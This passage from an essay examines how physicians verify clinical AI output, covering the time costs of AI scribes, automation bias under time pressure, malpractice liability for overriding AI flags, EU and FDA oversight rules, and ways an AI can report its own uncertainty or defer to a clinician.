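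Colleagues with nearly the same skills may also behave very differently. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) models a worker who chooses how much to delegate to an AI and how much of its output to verify, and finds that small changes in ability can cause an abrupt switch between verifying and simply delegating. Suppose a check is worth 2.1 minutes of a physician's time. A physician who needs 2 minutes per check should check everything, while a colleague who needs 2.2 minutes should check nothing. Real physicians don't follow such a sharp cutoff, but a department shouldn't assume that everyone checks about as much as the average.

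### Two hundred minutes a day

A primary care physician might see 20 patients a day and receive five AI outputs for each, such as a draft note, a risk score, a drug warning, a suggested diagnosis and a drafted message. At two minutes per check,

$$20 \times 5 \times 2 = 200 \text{ minutes}$$

or three hours and twenty minutes, over 40% of an eight-hour day. Two minutes is a guess. A glance at a risk score takes less, and the apixaban check would take much longer.

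A physician with 30 spare minutes a day could spend 18 seconds on each of the 100 outputs, or the full two minutes on 15 of them. At a 1% error rate, about one output a day is wrong, and 15 random checks a day would find an error roughly once every 13 working days. *Flow-by-Flow* points out that this limit on capacity remains even if an employer solves the problem of motivation.

Checking is much more efficient if the physician knows where errors are concentrated. Suppose nine out of ten errors fall in one-tenth of the outputs, such as those about drug doses in patients with kidney disease. Checking only those ten outputs takes 20 minutes a day and finds 45% of all errors, compared with 50% for checking everything. Bastani and Cachon therefore favour AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others over AI that is uniformly reliable.

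### Ten seconds per image

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether time pressure makes physicians rely on the AI. The 28 participants worked in pathology, and 25 were pathologists. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of stained tissue, then did so again two weeks later with an AI's prediction on the screen. In both rounds, half the images had a ten-second countdown. The predictions came from a working detection system. About half were highly accurate, and the rest were substantially too high or too low.

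Laboratories need these estimates to know whether a sample contains enough tumour DNA for a genetic test. Rosbach and colleagues therefore counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for direct DNA sequencing.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
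| Right judgements overturned by wrong AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those overturned cases | 19.4 points | 27.8 points |
| Reliance on the AI's number (0 = none, 1 = complete) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The AI brought the experts' estimates closer to the truth on average, and it helped most under the countdown. But in 38 of the 560 AI-supported estimates (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone moved to the wrong side of the threshold after seeing a wrong prediction. The countdown made no difference to how often this happened. The 7% is a share of all AI-supported estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it isn't the rate at which experts followed wrong predictions. Correct predictions moved an expert from the wrong side to the correct one only 29 times, so measured by the threshold, experts who changed sides with the AI lost more right answers than they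 gained.

Reliance on the AI rose under the countdown by a small but statistically significant amount. An expert whose own estimate was 20% and who saw a prediction of 40% would settle on about 29.6% without the countdown and 30.8% with it. Errors also grew, from 19.4 to 27.8 points, which is more worrying but much less certain. That result rests on 19 cases in each condition, and the errors varied so widely that chance could easily explain the difference.

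Rosbach and colleagues point out that time pressure in a real laboratory comes from the number of specimens waiting, not from a timer on each one. The experiment may also understate the problem because disagreeing took these experts little extra effort. Typing a different number took no longer than typing the AI's, and they had no sources to look up and no override to justify. Time pressure might affect those more demanding steps more than it affects looking at an image, which is what the experiment tested.

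### Text that reads well

A physician who has time to check only a few outputs carefully needs a reason to suspect some more than others. Poor writing may be one such reason when the output is a written answer.

Processing fluency is the ease with which people take in information. Psychologists have found that people tend to judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to read. In a 1999 experiment, Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colours that were easy or hard to read against a white background. People judged the easy-to-read statements true more often.

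Judging a text by its prose is often sensible. A junior doctor who doesn't understand a case may write a vague history, misuse a term and propose a plan that doesn't follow from the findings, so a senior colleague can suspect a problem before checking any facts. An LLM removes this clue because it writes wrong plans in the same assured prose as right ones.

There is good evidence that the polish of AI-written notes is a poor guide to their accuracy. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies of AI documentation, found that notes scored higher on organisation and readability than on accuracy. When different AI scribes processed the same consultation, only 35.8% of their statements were consistent. Reported rates suggest that 1.47% of the sentences in AI notes are fabricated, and that 44% of these fabrications could change the patient's diagnosis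 or treatment. In notes of 20 sentences, that would be about one serious fabrication in every eight notes. Omissions are more common still, and O'Kane and colleagues note that they may be particularly hard to find because the reader has to recognise what isn't there.

The idea that polished writing itself makes physicians less careful is an inference from general psychology. The closest evidence comes from a simulation by Biro and colleagues, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 90% found the drafts trustworthy, although participants missed two-thirds of the faulty ones on average. According to epocrates, they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. But no group saw the same errors in clumsy prose, so nobody knows how much the writing contributed.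 The physicians may have been in a hurry or not known the relevant facts.

O'Kane and colleagues cite evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by older speech recognition software from 63.6% to 7.8%. Reviewers may have found so many errors partly because misheard words often turn a sentence into nonsense.

### When careful checking cancels the saving

Hospitals buy much of this software to save time. A draft does that only if

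$$\text{time to write it oneself} > \text{time to read} + \text{time to check} + \text{time to correct}$$

AI scribes save physicians little time. The randomised trial in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) assigned 238 physicians to one of two scribes or to their usual practice. Microsoft's DAX Copilot did not significantly change the time spent on notes, while Nabla cut it by 9.5% relative to the control group. UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that Nabla users saved 41 seconds per note, but the control group also got 18 seconds faster. An extra 23 seconds of checking per note would cancel the difference.

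That may be too pessimistic, since physicians used Nabla in only 29.5% of visits. If the average covers all their notes and the whole saving came from those the AI drafted, the saving was about 78 seconds per AI-drafted note.

Larger studies suggest similar savings. Mass General Brigham's *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use* describes a comparison of more than 1,800 scribe users with 6,770 other clinicians, which found 16 fewer minutes of documentation a day among the scribe users. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports a reduction of 0.36 hours a day, from a trial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* reports a saving of 73 seconds per encounter in an emergency department. The table converts the daily figures to time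 per visit, assuming 20 visits a day.

| Source | Reported saving | Seconds per visit |
|---|---|---|
| UCLA Health (Nabla) | 23 seconds per note | 23, or about 78 per AI-drafted note |
| Mass General Brigham | 16 minutes a day | 48 |
| Consultant360 | 0.36 hours a day | 65 |
| *Ambient AI Scribes and Emergency Department Documentation Burden* | 73 seconds per encounter | 73 |

Two additional minutes of checking per note would eliminate every one of these savings. The measured times already include whatever checking physicians do now. The savings are real if that checking is thorough, but if it is a quick skim, they come partly from review that nobody is doing. AHRQ also notes that clinicians may review the AI's output less carefully to get the promised relief.

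In one emergency network, the time saved with AI disappeared when researchers compared each clinician's AI-assisted notes with the same clinician's other notes. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found that among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both ways, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without, which is not a significant difference. Notes were ready hours earlier with AI because clinicians started on them sooner.

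Estimates that count only reading and typing look more favourable. Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, estimated that 248 notes would take 17.4 hours to type by hand and 10.3 hours with the scribe. The second figure includes 3.1 hours for reading the drafts, or 45 seconds each, at a typical adult's reading speed. Checking a note against one's memory of a patient is slower. If it took a little over three times as long, the 7.1-hour saving would disappear. Physicians also made many changes to the drafts, and 76% of these were additions, which fits the finding that AI notes mostly fail by leaving things out.

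Preston, Habli and colleagues (2026), in *The Myth of Effortless Clinical Documentation Automation*, explain why reviewing an AI scribe's note is awkward. The physician may have to check it from memory hours later, after several similar consultations. An employer who introduced the scribe to save time may also expect the review to be quick. If the physician misses an error, someone else may have to fix it. For example, a scribe might turn "we could consider a scan" into a plan for a scan, leaving a clerk or another physician who wasn't at the consultation to sort it out. The paper is a commentary and doesn't measure this extra work, but studies of the physician's own time would miss it.

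AI-drafted replies to patients have a similar problem. In one of the 146,000 patient-portal conversations that Dartmouth researchers studied, a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux complained of constant nausea. The AI's draft suggested that the medication might require a change of diet, but the physician asked whether she might be pregnant. Light editing could not have turned the draft into that reply. Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author of the study, guesses in Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) that drafts help substantially only when physicians edit less than 30% of the content. The team has not yet measured how long the editing takes.

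Reading unused drafts also takes time. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) found that staff at a New York health system used 19.4% of drafts, and that the software produced a draft for every message, including the 80% that received no reply. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds per response. If a physician reads five drafts and uses one, spending an average of five seconds on each of the four rejected drafts cancels that saving.

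Some tasks leave far more time for checking an LLM's draft. In *Large language models versus expert clinicians in optimizing Chinese patient education materials*, clinicians took 18.5 minutes to rewrite a leaflet about jaw disorders themselves and 5.1 minutes to review an LLM's version. The reviewed leaflets were as accurate as those the clinicians wrote alone. A leaflet takes a long time to write and contains general medical facts that an expert already knows, whereas a consultation note is quick to write and the evidence for it is mostly in the physician's memory.

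Results can also vary within one task. A pathologist in *Enhancing Clinical Workflow Efficiency in Flow Cytometry Reporting with LLMs* finished 20 reports in 29% less time on average when starting from AI drafts, but three of the reports took longer.

An AI scribe may be worth having even if it saves no time. Physicians in the UCLA trial reported less exhaustion and a lighter task load with either product, including the one that didn't make them faster, though larger studies are needed to confirm this. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than starting from a blank page. Some clinicians also limit how much they have to check. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, those who don't extensively edit drafts often use the AI only for the sections of a note they consider more reliable.

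## Who is held responsible when the physician and the AI disagree

Overriding the AI takes time and also carries legal risk. If a physician rejects the AI's advice and the patient is then harmed, the patient or the family may sue, and experiments with mock jurors suggest that the disagreement makes the case harder to defend.

### The same missed bleed, with and without AI

In a study published in *NEJM AI* in June 2025, Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues asked more than 1,300 lay people to act as jurors in hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed on a CT scan, and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed lung cancer, and the patient died. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes five versions of the story, which the researchers assigned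 at random. One version did not involve AI. In the others, an AI had also read the scan and had either missed the abnormality or flagged it, and some participants also learned the AI's error rate.

| Brain-bleed case | Jurors who sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI | just over 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed it, and jurors knew how often its all-clears are wrong | about 33% |
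| AI flagged the bleed | 72.9% |

*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports that in the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the plaintiff when the AI had flagged the cancer. This share was also larger than when the AI had agreed with the radiologist.

The radiologist makes the same mistake in every row of the table. Dismissing a correct AI flag raised the risk of losing the case by about 17 percentage points compared with having no AI. An AI that made the same mistake may have helped the defence a little, but each group had at most about 270 people, so a six-point difference could be due to chance.

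Jurors were more lenient when they knew the AI's error rate. The rate in the third row is the false omission rate, the share of scans the AI calls clear that contain an abnormality. A juror who knows that the software also misses bleeds has some reason to think this one was hard to see. Bettelheim reports that error rates also helped radiologists who had dismissed a flag. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" until someone tells them otherwise. A radiologist can use this defence only if somebody has measured the product's error rate and disclosed it.

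The jurors had some reason for their view, because a flag is evidence. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection*, a study of brain bleeds on emergency CT scans, found that AI detected 95.91% of the bleeds but also flagged 12.65% of the scans without one. If 100 of 1,000 patients have a bleed, that AI flags about 96 of them and about 114 of the other 900. A flag therefore raises the chance of a bleed from 10% to about 46%, and a radiologist who dismisses it has had a warning that a radiologist working without AI would not have.

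But a radiologist using that AI also has to dismiss 114 of the 210 flags to do the job properly, and a jury will hear only about a flag that turned out to be right. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on an older version of this problem. Once someone has pointed out an abnormality and jurors can see it, it is hard to persuade them to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI's mark points out the abnormality in advance, and *Radiologist burnout* notes that some institutions keep such marks permanently in their image archives.

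The radiologists in the brain-bleed study missed only 12 bleeds, and the AI had detected all 12. A lawsuit over any of them would have resembled the version of the mock case in which nearly three-quarters of the jurors blamed the radiologist. As the software gets better at finding bleeds, it will have detected a larger share of the ones radiologists miss.

In a follow-up with the same brain-bleed case, Bernstein and colleagues varied whether the radiologist read the scan once or twice. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still called it clear. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% of jurors found the radiologist at fault after a single reading and 53% after two. The second reading didn't help the patient, because the radiologist missed the bleed both times, but it made the radiologist look careful. That gives a department a legal reason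 to have its radiologists read scans twice, if they can find the time. It also gives radiologists a reason to record a second reading that was only cursory.

### When following the advice does the harm

In all of these cases, the radiologist wrongly called a scan clear. None of the jurors heard about a radiologist who accepted a false alarm and sent a healthy patient for a dangerous procedure. The experiments measure the legal risk of overriding a flag but not of following one, so they can't show which is safer in court.

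An older line of experiments covers both accepting and rejecting an AI's advice, though the advice concerns treatment rather than image flags. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave each of 2,000 US adults one of four scenarios in which a physician accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation and the patient was harmed. *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment in the United States and extended it to Germany. It included German physicians as well as lay people because German courts rely heavily on medical experts appointed by the court.

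The patient in the story has ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either a standard or a nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. The physician either accepts the advice or gives the other dose, and the patient deteriorates as a result. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether other reasonably careful practitioners could have made the same decision.

| AI's advice and physician's response | Dose the patient received | US lay people (1,202) | German physicians (248) | German lay people (1,358) |
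|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, accepted | Standard | 5.45 | 6.03 | 5.24 |
| Nonstandard, rejected | Standard | 5.03 | 5.79 | 4.94 |
| Nonstandard, accepted | Nonstandard | 5.16 | 6.07 | 4.80 |
| Standard, rejected | Nonstandard | 4.74 | 5.31 | 4.73 |

The first two rows differ only in whether the AI agreed with the physician. In both, the physician gave the standard dose and the patient suffered the same harm, but US lay participants rated the decision 0.42 points lower when the AI had advised against it. Ratings in the last two rows also differ by 0.42 points, so the AI's support raised these participants' ratings by about the same amount whether the treatment was standard or unusual. German physicians valued the AI's support mainly when the treatment was unusual.

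In all three groups, accepting nonstandard AI advice looked about as reasonable as rejecting it, and accepting standard advice looked better. A physician concerned only with liability would therefore have little reason to override the AI. Legal scholars had feared the opposite, that malpractice law would scare physicians away from unusual AI advice because courts favour standard care.

The effect is modest, though, and every average rating is above the middle of the scale. Participants also rated reasonableness rather than reaching a verdict, and reading a short scenario isn't much like sitting through a trial, where US jurors hear rival experts argue about what a careful physician would have done. Few real precedents exist to compare these experiments with.

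### A nodule the physician thinks is harmless

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who sees a thyroid nodule on ultrasound that looks like a benign cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious for cancer. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful care. If the physician overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the physician may be liable.

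A simple model shows how these pressures add up. The physician orders the biopsy when

$$r \times (H + L) + W > B$$

where $r$ is the chance of cancer, $H$ the harm of a delayed diagnosis, $L$ the physician's expected loss from a lawsuit if there is a delay, $W$ the work of justifying an override and $B$ the burden of a biopsy. Suppose $B$ is 1 and $H$ is 50, and that the physician fears a lawsuit as much as the harm to the patient. The mock-jury figures suggest that dismissing a flag makes losing about 1.3 times as likely as it would be without AI (72.9% against 56%), which would raise $L$ from 50 to 65.

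| What the physician takes into account | Orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer exceeds |
|---|---|
| Only the patient | 2% |
| Also a possible lawsuit ($L = 50$) | 1% |
| Also the extra blame for dismissing a flag ($L = 65$) | 0.87% |
| Also the work of justifying an override ($W = 0.5$) | 0.43% |

If the chance of cancer is between 0.43% and 2%, this patient has a biopsy but would have been better off without one. Bernstein worries about the same outcome in radiology, where physicians may order scans and tests to protect themselves. The numbers are invented, apart from the factor of 1.3, but the example shows that extra blame from jurors may be a small part of the problem. The paperwork matters more in this example, and a hospital can reduce it without a change in the law.

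### Who should answer for the mistake

The Federation of State Medical Boards represents the bodies that license and discipline US physicians. Its April 2024 policy holds the physician accountable for the use of AI in a patient's care. This has the advantage that the patient knows who is responsible, and that person is usually the last one who could have stopped the error. The policy also reflects the limits of the boards' power, since they can discipline a doctor but not a software company.

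The best objection to holding physicians responsible is that they can't answer for what they can't control. In *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*, Bettelheim (2026) gives an example from the American Medical Association (AMA) in which an AI makes a plausible recommendation from incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and the physician may have no way to verify the inputs. The law professor Nicholson Price argues in *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2026) that giving the physician final responsibility "poorly reflects the reality of modern medical technology and practice". Yet Johns Hopkins researchers, whom Bettelheim quotes, found that people consistently saw physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers argued that responsibility "unduly shifts to the human operator".

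Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for AI safety from developers to doctors who already work at the limits of their time and attention. A wrongful-death case in Alabama over software that screened for heart abnormalities supports their argument. According to Bettelheim, the developer escaped liability because its licence agreement left final medical decisions to doctors. That term protected the company whether or not the physician could have caught the error.

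However, physicians do catch many errors when they have good evidence of their own. In the brain-bleed study, radiologists found all 45 bleeds that the AI had missed, and they wrongly reported a bleed in only 0.17% of clear scans, compared with the AI's 12.65%. Without the radiologists, the AI's errors would have gone uncorrected. The endocrinologist with the thyroid nodule also has independent evidence and has already noticed the disagreement. Acting on it is risky for the physician, which is a reason to change the penalties but not necessarily the role. Patients also want someone to check the AI. In the focus groups described in *Patient apprehensions about the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare*, participants expected their clinicians to protect them from the AI's mistakes. One said, "The AI is not responsible; that's just a tool."

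### The shield that doctors want

In November 2026 the AMA called for state and federal laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. Under the AMA's proposal, hospitals, insurers and other organisations that require physicians to use a particular product would be responsible for harmful errors that result.

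The proposal followed an AMA framework that gives physicians, developers and healthcare organisations distinct responsibilities, according to *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026). *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) adds that the framework targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which are contract terms that decide who pays if someone sues. A hospital may be able to negotiate these terms, but a physician who has to use whatever the hospital bought cannot. NSO's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* advises buyers to demand that the developer indemnify them, carry adequate insurance and exempt them from the disclaimers in its terms of use.

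Disclosure might help physicians even without a liability shield, since the mock jurors blamed radiologists less when the jurors knew the AI's error rate. It could also help physicians decide which outputs to check before anything goes wrong.

The main objection to the shield is that it could leave patients unable to sue anyone successfully. Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor quoted in Medical Brief, points out that patients may struggle to get information about how an AI product works, propose a reasonable alternative design, or prove that the product caused the harm. The parties may also blame one another or have contracts that shift liability between them. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis is more optimistic. He told Axios that US courts are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. If Hilbert is right, the shield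 would harm patients less, but physicians would also need it less.

A shield could also give physicians less reason to check the AI's output, since they would bear even less of the harm from a missed error. The AMA would presumably answer that the shield covers only intended use. But if a product's instructions require the physician to review every output, a plaintiff could argue that anyone who missed an obvious error didn't use the product as intended. Courts would then have to decide what counts as adequate review, which is much the same question they face without a shield.

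The AMA's other policies make its position harder to defend fully. Texas Medical Association's *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert* describes an AMA policy requiring clinical AI to work with a physician-led team and under the treating physician's direction. The AMA can't easily ask for physicians to have both direction over a tool and protection from its errors. The case for protection is strongest where the hospital requires the tool or the physician can't see its inputs, and weakest where the physician chose the tool and had the evidence to prove it wrong.

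Physicians may also become liable for not using AI. Tambone and colleagues use the term "professional exigibility" for the point at which a validated AI capability is so established and accessible that a professional could reasonably be expected to consider it. Protecting physicians who use AI from liability would give them another reason to adopt it early.

### What the law asks of the software and the hospital

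Safety regulation applies before anyone is hurt, and the European Union's rules are more explicit than those of the United States. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or override its output, and stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems, such as hospitals, to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

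Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues (2026), in *The EU AI Act*, expect most clinical AI tools to count as high-risk. Fines for breaking the rules on high-risk tools can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but only 26% of hospital representatives in an EU study felt ready. The rules were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as emergency triage, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

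The performance of AI-trained physicians in the Qazi trial suggests that awareness of automation bias is a weak protection. Authority and support could matter more, depending on how hospitals interpret "support." The Act doesn't specify how many minutes a physician should have for each output.

*Establishing new boundaries for medical liability* (Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto, 2025) describes a hypothetical clinic that buys a fast decision-support system that outperforms physicians. The clinic makes its physicians "controllers" who review the system's output instead of assessing patients fully, and it gives them more patients because reviewing takes less time. Most physicians would probably end up accepting whatever the system suggests. Every case could still have a named overseer, a competent physician with the authority to override the system. Giorgetti and colleagues warn that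 oversight would then be a "hollow requirement" that serves mainly to identify someone to blame, with the physician as a "liability sponge" for errors caused by the software or the clinic's workflow.

US law regulates some clinical software more lightly if physicians can review the basis of its recommendations. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device, but a 2016 law exempts some decision-support software for health professionals. To qualify, the software must let them review that basis independently, so that they need not rely primarily on its recommendations. It must also meet other conditions, including that it doesn't analyse medical images. A tool that marks tumours on a scan therefore can't qualify, but one that recommends a drug and shows the guideline behind the recommendation might.

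The FDA revised its guidance on this exemption in January 2026. It said it would generally not enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add inappropriate options to their output. But a physician who sees a single recommendation has no alternatives to compare it with, and may find it easier just to accept it.

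The exemption depends on whether a professional could review the basis for a recommendation, and nobody has to show that professionals actually do so. The FDA accepts that there may be no time for review when a decision is urgent, but it judges whether there is time by the kind of decision, not by how many patients are waiting. The apixaban advice in the earlier example could include a link to the drug's label, but the physician would still have to find the two-of-three rule and weigh the patient. Whether visible evidence makes independent review possible in practice is partly an empirical question.

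A legal duty to review ensures that there is a reviewer, and often a record, but there is little reason to expect that the duty alone will make the review careful. Cigna's own rule that a doctor must evaluate medical necessity didn't prevent the reported 1.2-second denials. It did give patients grounds to sue, but that helped only years later. A stricter rule could put more of the duty on whoever controls the workflow. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal to check, from procurement onwards, that physicians have what they need to oversee a system, including time to assess its output. A hospital that can't provide that time would then be at fault even before a physician missed an error.

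Price asks how performance standards could account for differences among the people in the loop and the situations they face. One way would be to test the software together with physicians like those who will use it, at the pace they will work, and to approve the combination only if it performs well. Developers would then have to show how many errors physicians catch, instead of assuming that they will catch them.

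## Whether the AI should state its own uncertainty

A physician who has time to check only 15 of the day's 100 AI outputs needs to know which 15 to check. The software could help by reporting how likely each output is to be wrong, which a physician can't tell from an LLM's prose. People disagree about whether the software should do this, and the evidence on whether current software can do it is mixed.

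### Whose job it is to doubt

In Managed Healthcare Executive's *Overcoming the overconfidence problem* (2026), Maximin Lange of King's College London argues that an AI system should "communicate uncertainty visibly", because a clinician on a busy shift can't keep second-guessing a tool that sounds certain. Lange describes watching LLMs make fluent recommendations about patients whose circumstances were missing from their training data, with the same stated confidence as for a textbook case.

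Lange works with a group that wants medical AI to be "humble". Its leader is Leo Anthony Celi, a physician and researcher at MIT. *Beyond overconfidence* (Cajas Ordóñez, Castro and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the group's framework, BODHI, with a fictional system named HECTOR. HECTOR reads the chest X-ray of a 78-year-old, reports a 72% probability of fluid in the lungs, and adds, "You might know something I don't." When the resident asks what it is unsure of, HECTOR highlights a patch of the left lung and says that its training data came mostly from younger patients.

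MIT News' *How to create “humble” AI* describes a design in which one module makes the model score its own certainty. If its confidence exceeds what the evidence supports, the system flags the mismatch and requests a specific test or detail of the patient's history, or recommends a specialist. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues would make the response depend on how unusual the case is and how much harm a mistake could do. An unusual case would prompt questions, and a life-threatening one would go to a human even if it looked simple.

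The first argument for leaving the physician, rather than the AI, to judge uncertainty is that the software may lack important information. In the apixaban example, the only weight on record was two years old. A system could reasonably assign high confidence to the full dose and still be wrong because the patient has since lost weight. Only someone in the room can notice that her clothes have become loose. A model that gets a case wrong may also misjudge how hard the case is, so its stated confidence can be wrong too. And since US medical boards hold the physician accountable, one could argue that the physician should decide how far to trust the tool.

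The software and the physician can also divide the duty. Software can estimate how often it has been right in similar cases, which no physician could do from memory, and the physician knows the patient. Celi's group comes close to this view. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues expect clinicians to seek more information when the AI's confidence is low, question advice that contradicts their own judgement, and look for evidence against it. The division makes sense only if the software's estimate is reasonably good and physicians use it.

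### Ways to express doubt

The simplest way is a number, such as "pneumonia, 80%". The number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 80 of every 100 answers given at 80% confidence are right. If only 60 are right, the system is overconfident. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into groups by stated confidence and averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy:

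$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\right|$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. Suppose a system gives 60 answers at 90% confidence and gets 48 (80%) right, and gives 40 answers at 70% confidence and gets 28 (70%) right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06, or six percentage points.

Good calibration isn't enough, though. Both systems in this invented example are perfectly calibrated, and both are right in 90 of 100 cases:

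| | Stated confidence | Cases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 90% | 100 | 10 |
| System B, surer cases | 95% | 80 | 4 |
| System B, less sure cases | 70% | 20 | 6 |

A physician with time to check 20 outputs would reach about two of system A's errors and six of system B's. System A's uncertainty estimate is accurate, but it doesn't help physicians choose which outputs to check.

Verbal hedges, such as "probably pneumonia, although a clot is possible", are easier to read than percentages but vaguer. One physician might take "probably" to mean 60% and another 90%. Hedges may still help. *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models* (Boie, Reis and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that people rely less on an LLM's wrong answers when it expresses uncertainty.

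Conformal prediction produces a list of possible diagnoses that includes the right one at a guaranteed rate. For a rate of 90%, a developer could do the following:

1. Collect 99 cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. Note the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis in each case.
3. Rank these probabilities from highest to lowest and take the 90th. Suppose it is 15%.
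4. For each new patient, list every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 15%.

If the model gives a new patient 60% for pneumonia, 25% for a blood clot in the lung and 10% for heart failure, the list contains pneumonia and the clot. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are badly calibrated, as long as new patients resemble the 99. But it holds only on average, so the list could include the right diagnosis for 95% of patients with common diseases and only 40% of those with a rare one. A poor model also meets the guarantee by producing long lists, and a list of nine diagnoses doesn't help a physician much.

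Physicians may not read a list as a sign of doubt, either. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes a study by Spitzer and colleagues (2026) in which presenting an LLM's output as a differential diagnosis (a list of conditions that could explain the findings) made radiologists more likely to follow wrong suggestions. Those lists came without a coverage guarantee, but it isn't clear that one would change how people read them.

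Finally, a system can abstain, meaning it declines to answer and leaves the case to the physician. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) presents a method that guarantees a limit on the error rate among the questions a system answers. If a system answers 600 of 1,000 questions and gets 12 wrong, its error rate is 2%. A physician still has to answer the other 400, so a low error rate is not very informative without the share of questions answered.

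Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, point out that abstention mixes cases where the system lacks a fact that someone could easily supply, such as a potassium level, with cases that need a physician's judgement. They therefore let models choose whether to diagnose, ask for one more piece of evidence or defer to a clinician.

### When the AI should hand over the case

Somebody has to decide how much doubt is too much. A system should hand over a case when

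$$\text{chance of error} \times \text{cost of error} > \text{cost of referral}$$

Suppose a referral takes six minutes of a physician's time and a mistake does as much harm as losing 60 minutes of that time. The system should refer the case if its chance of error is above 10%. If the mistake would do as much harm as losing 600 minutes, the threshold falls to 1%.

This rule fails when the system is overconfident. A system that reports 95% confidence but is right only 80% of the time would not refer cases where an error does 60 minutes' worth of harm, because it would calculate the expected harm as three minutes per case. The actual expected harm is 12 minutes, twice the time a referral takes.

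The rule also assumes that the physician will get the case right. Physicians err too, so a better version is

$$(\text{AI's chance of error} - \text{physician's chance of error}) \times \text{cost of error} > \text{cost of referral}$$

If the AI would be wrong in 15% of such cases and the physician in 12%, a referral prevents harm equivalent to 1.8 minutes on average but takes six minutes. An unsure AI should then keep the case, because the physician would do only slightly better.

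Estimating this difference from past cases is known as learned deferral. CoDoC, which Google researchers published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023, was an early medical example. It used the AI's confidence scores, the clinicians' own readings and the eventual diagnoses to learn at which scores the clinician was more likely than the AI to be right. On historical breast-screening data from the UK, it produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading without missing more cancers, and it would have cut clinicians' workload by 66%. CoDoC worked with systems that give each image a single score, and deciding when to trust an LLM's treatment plan is much harder.

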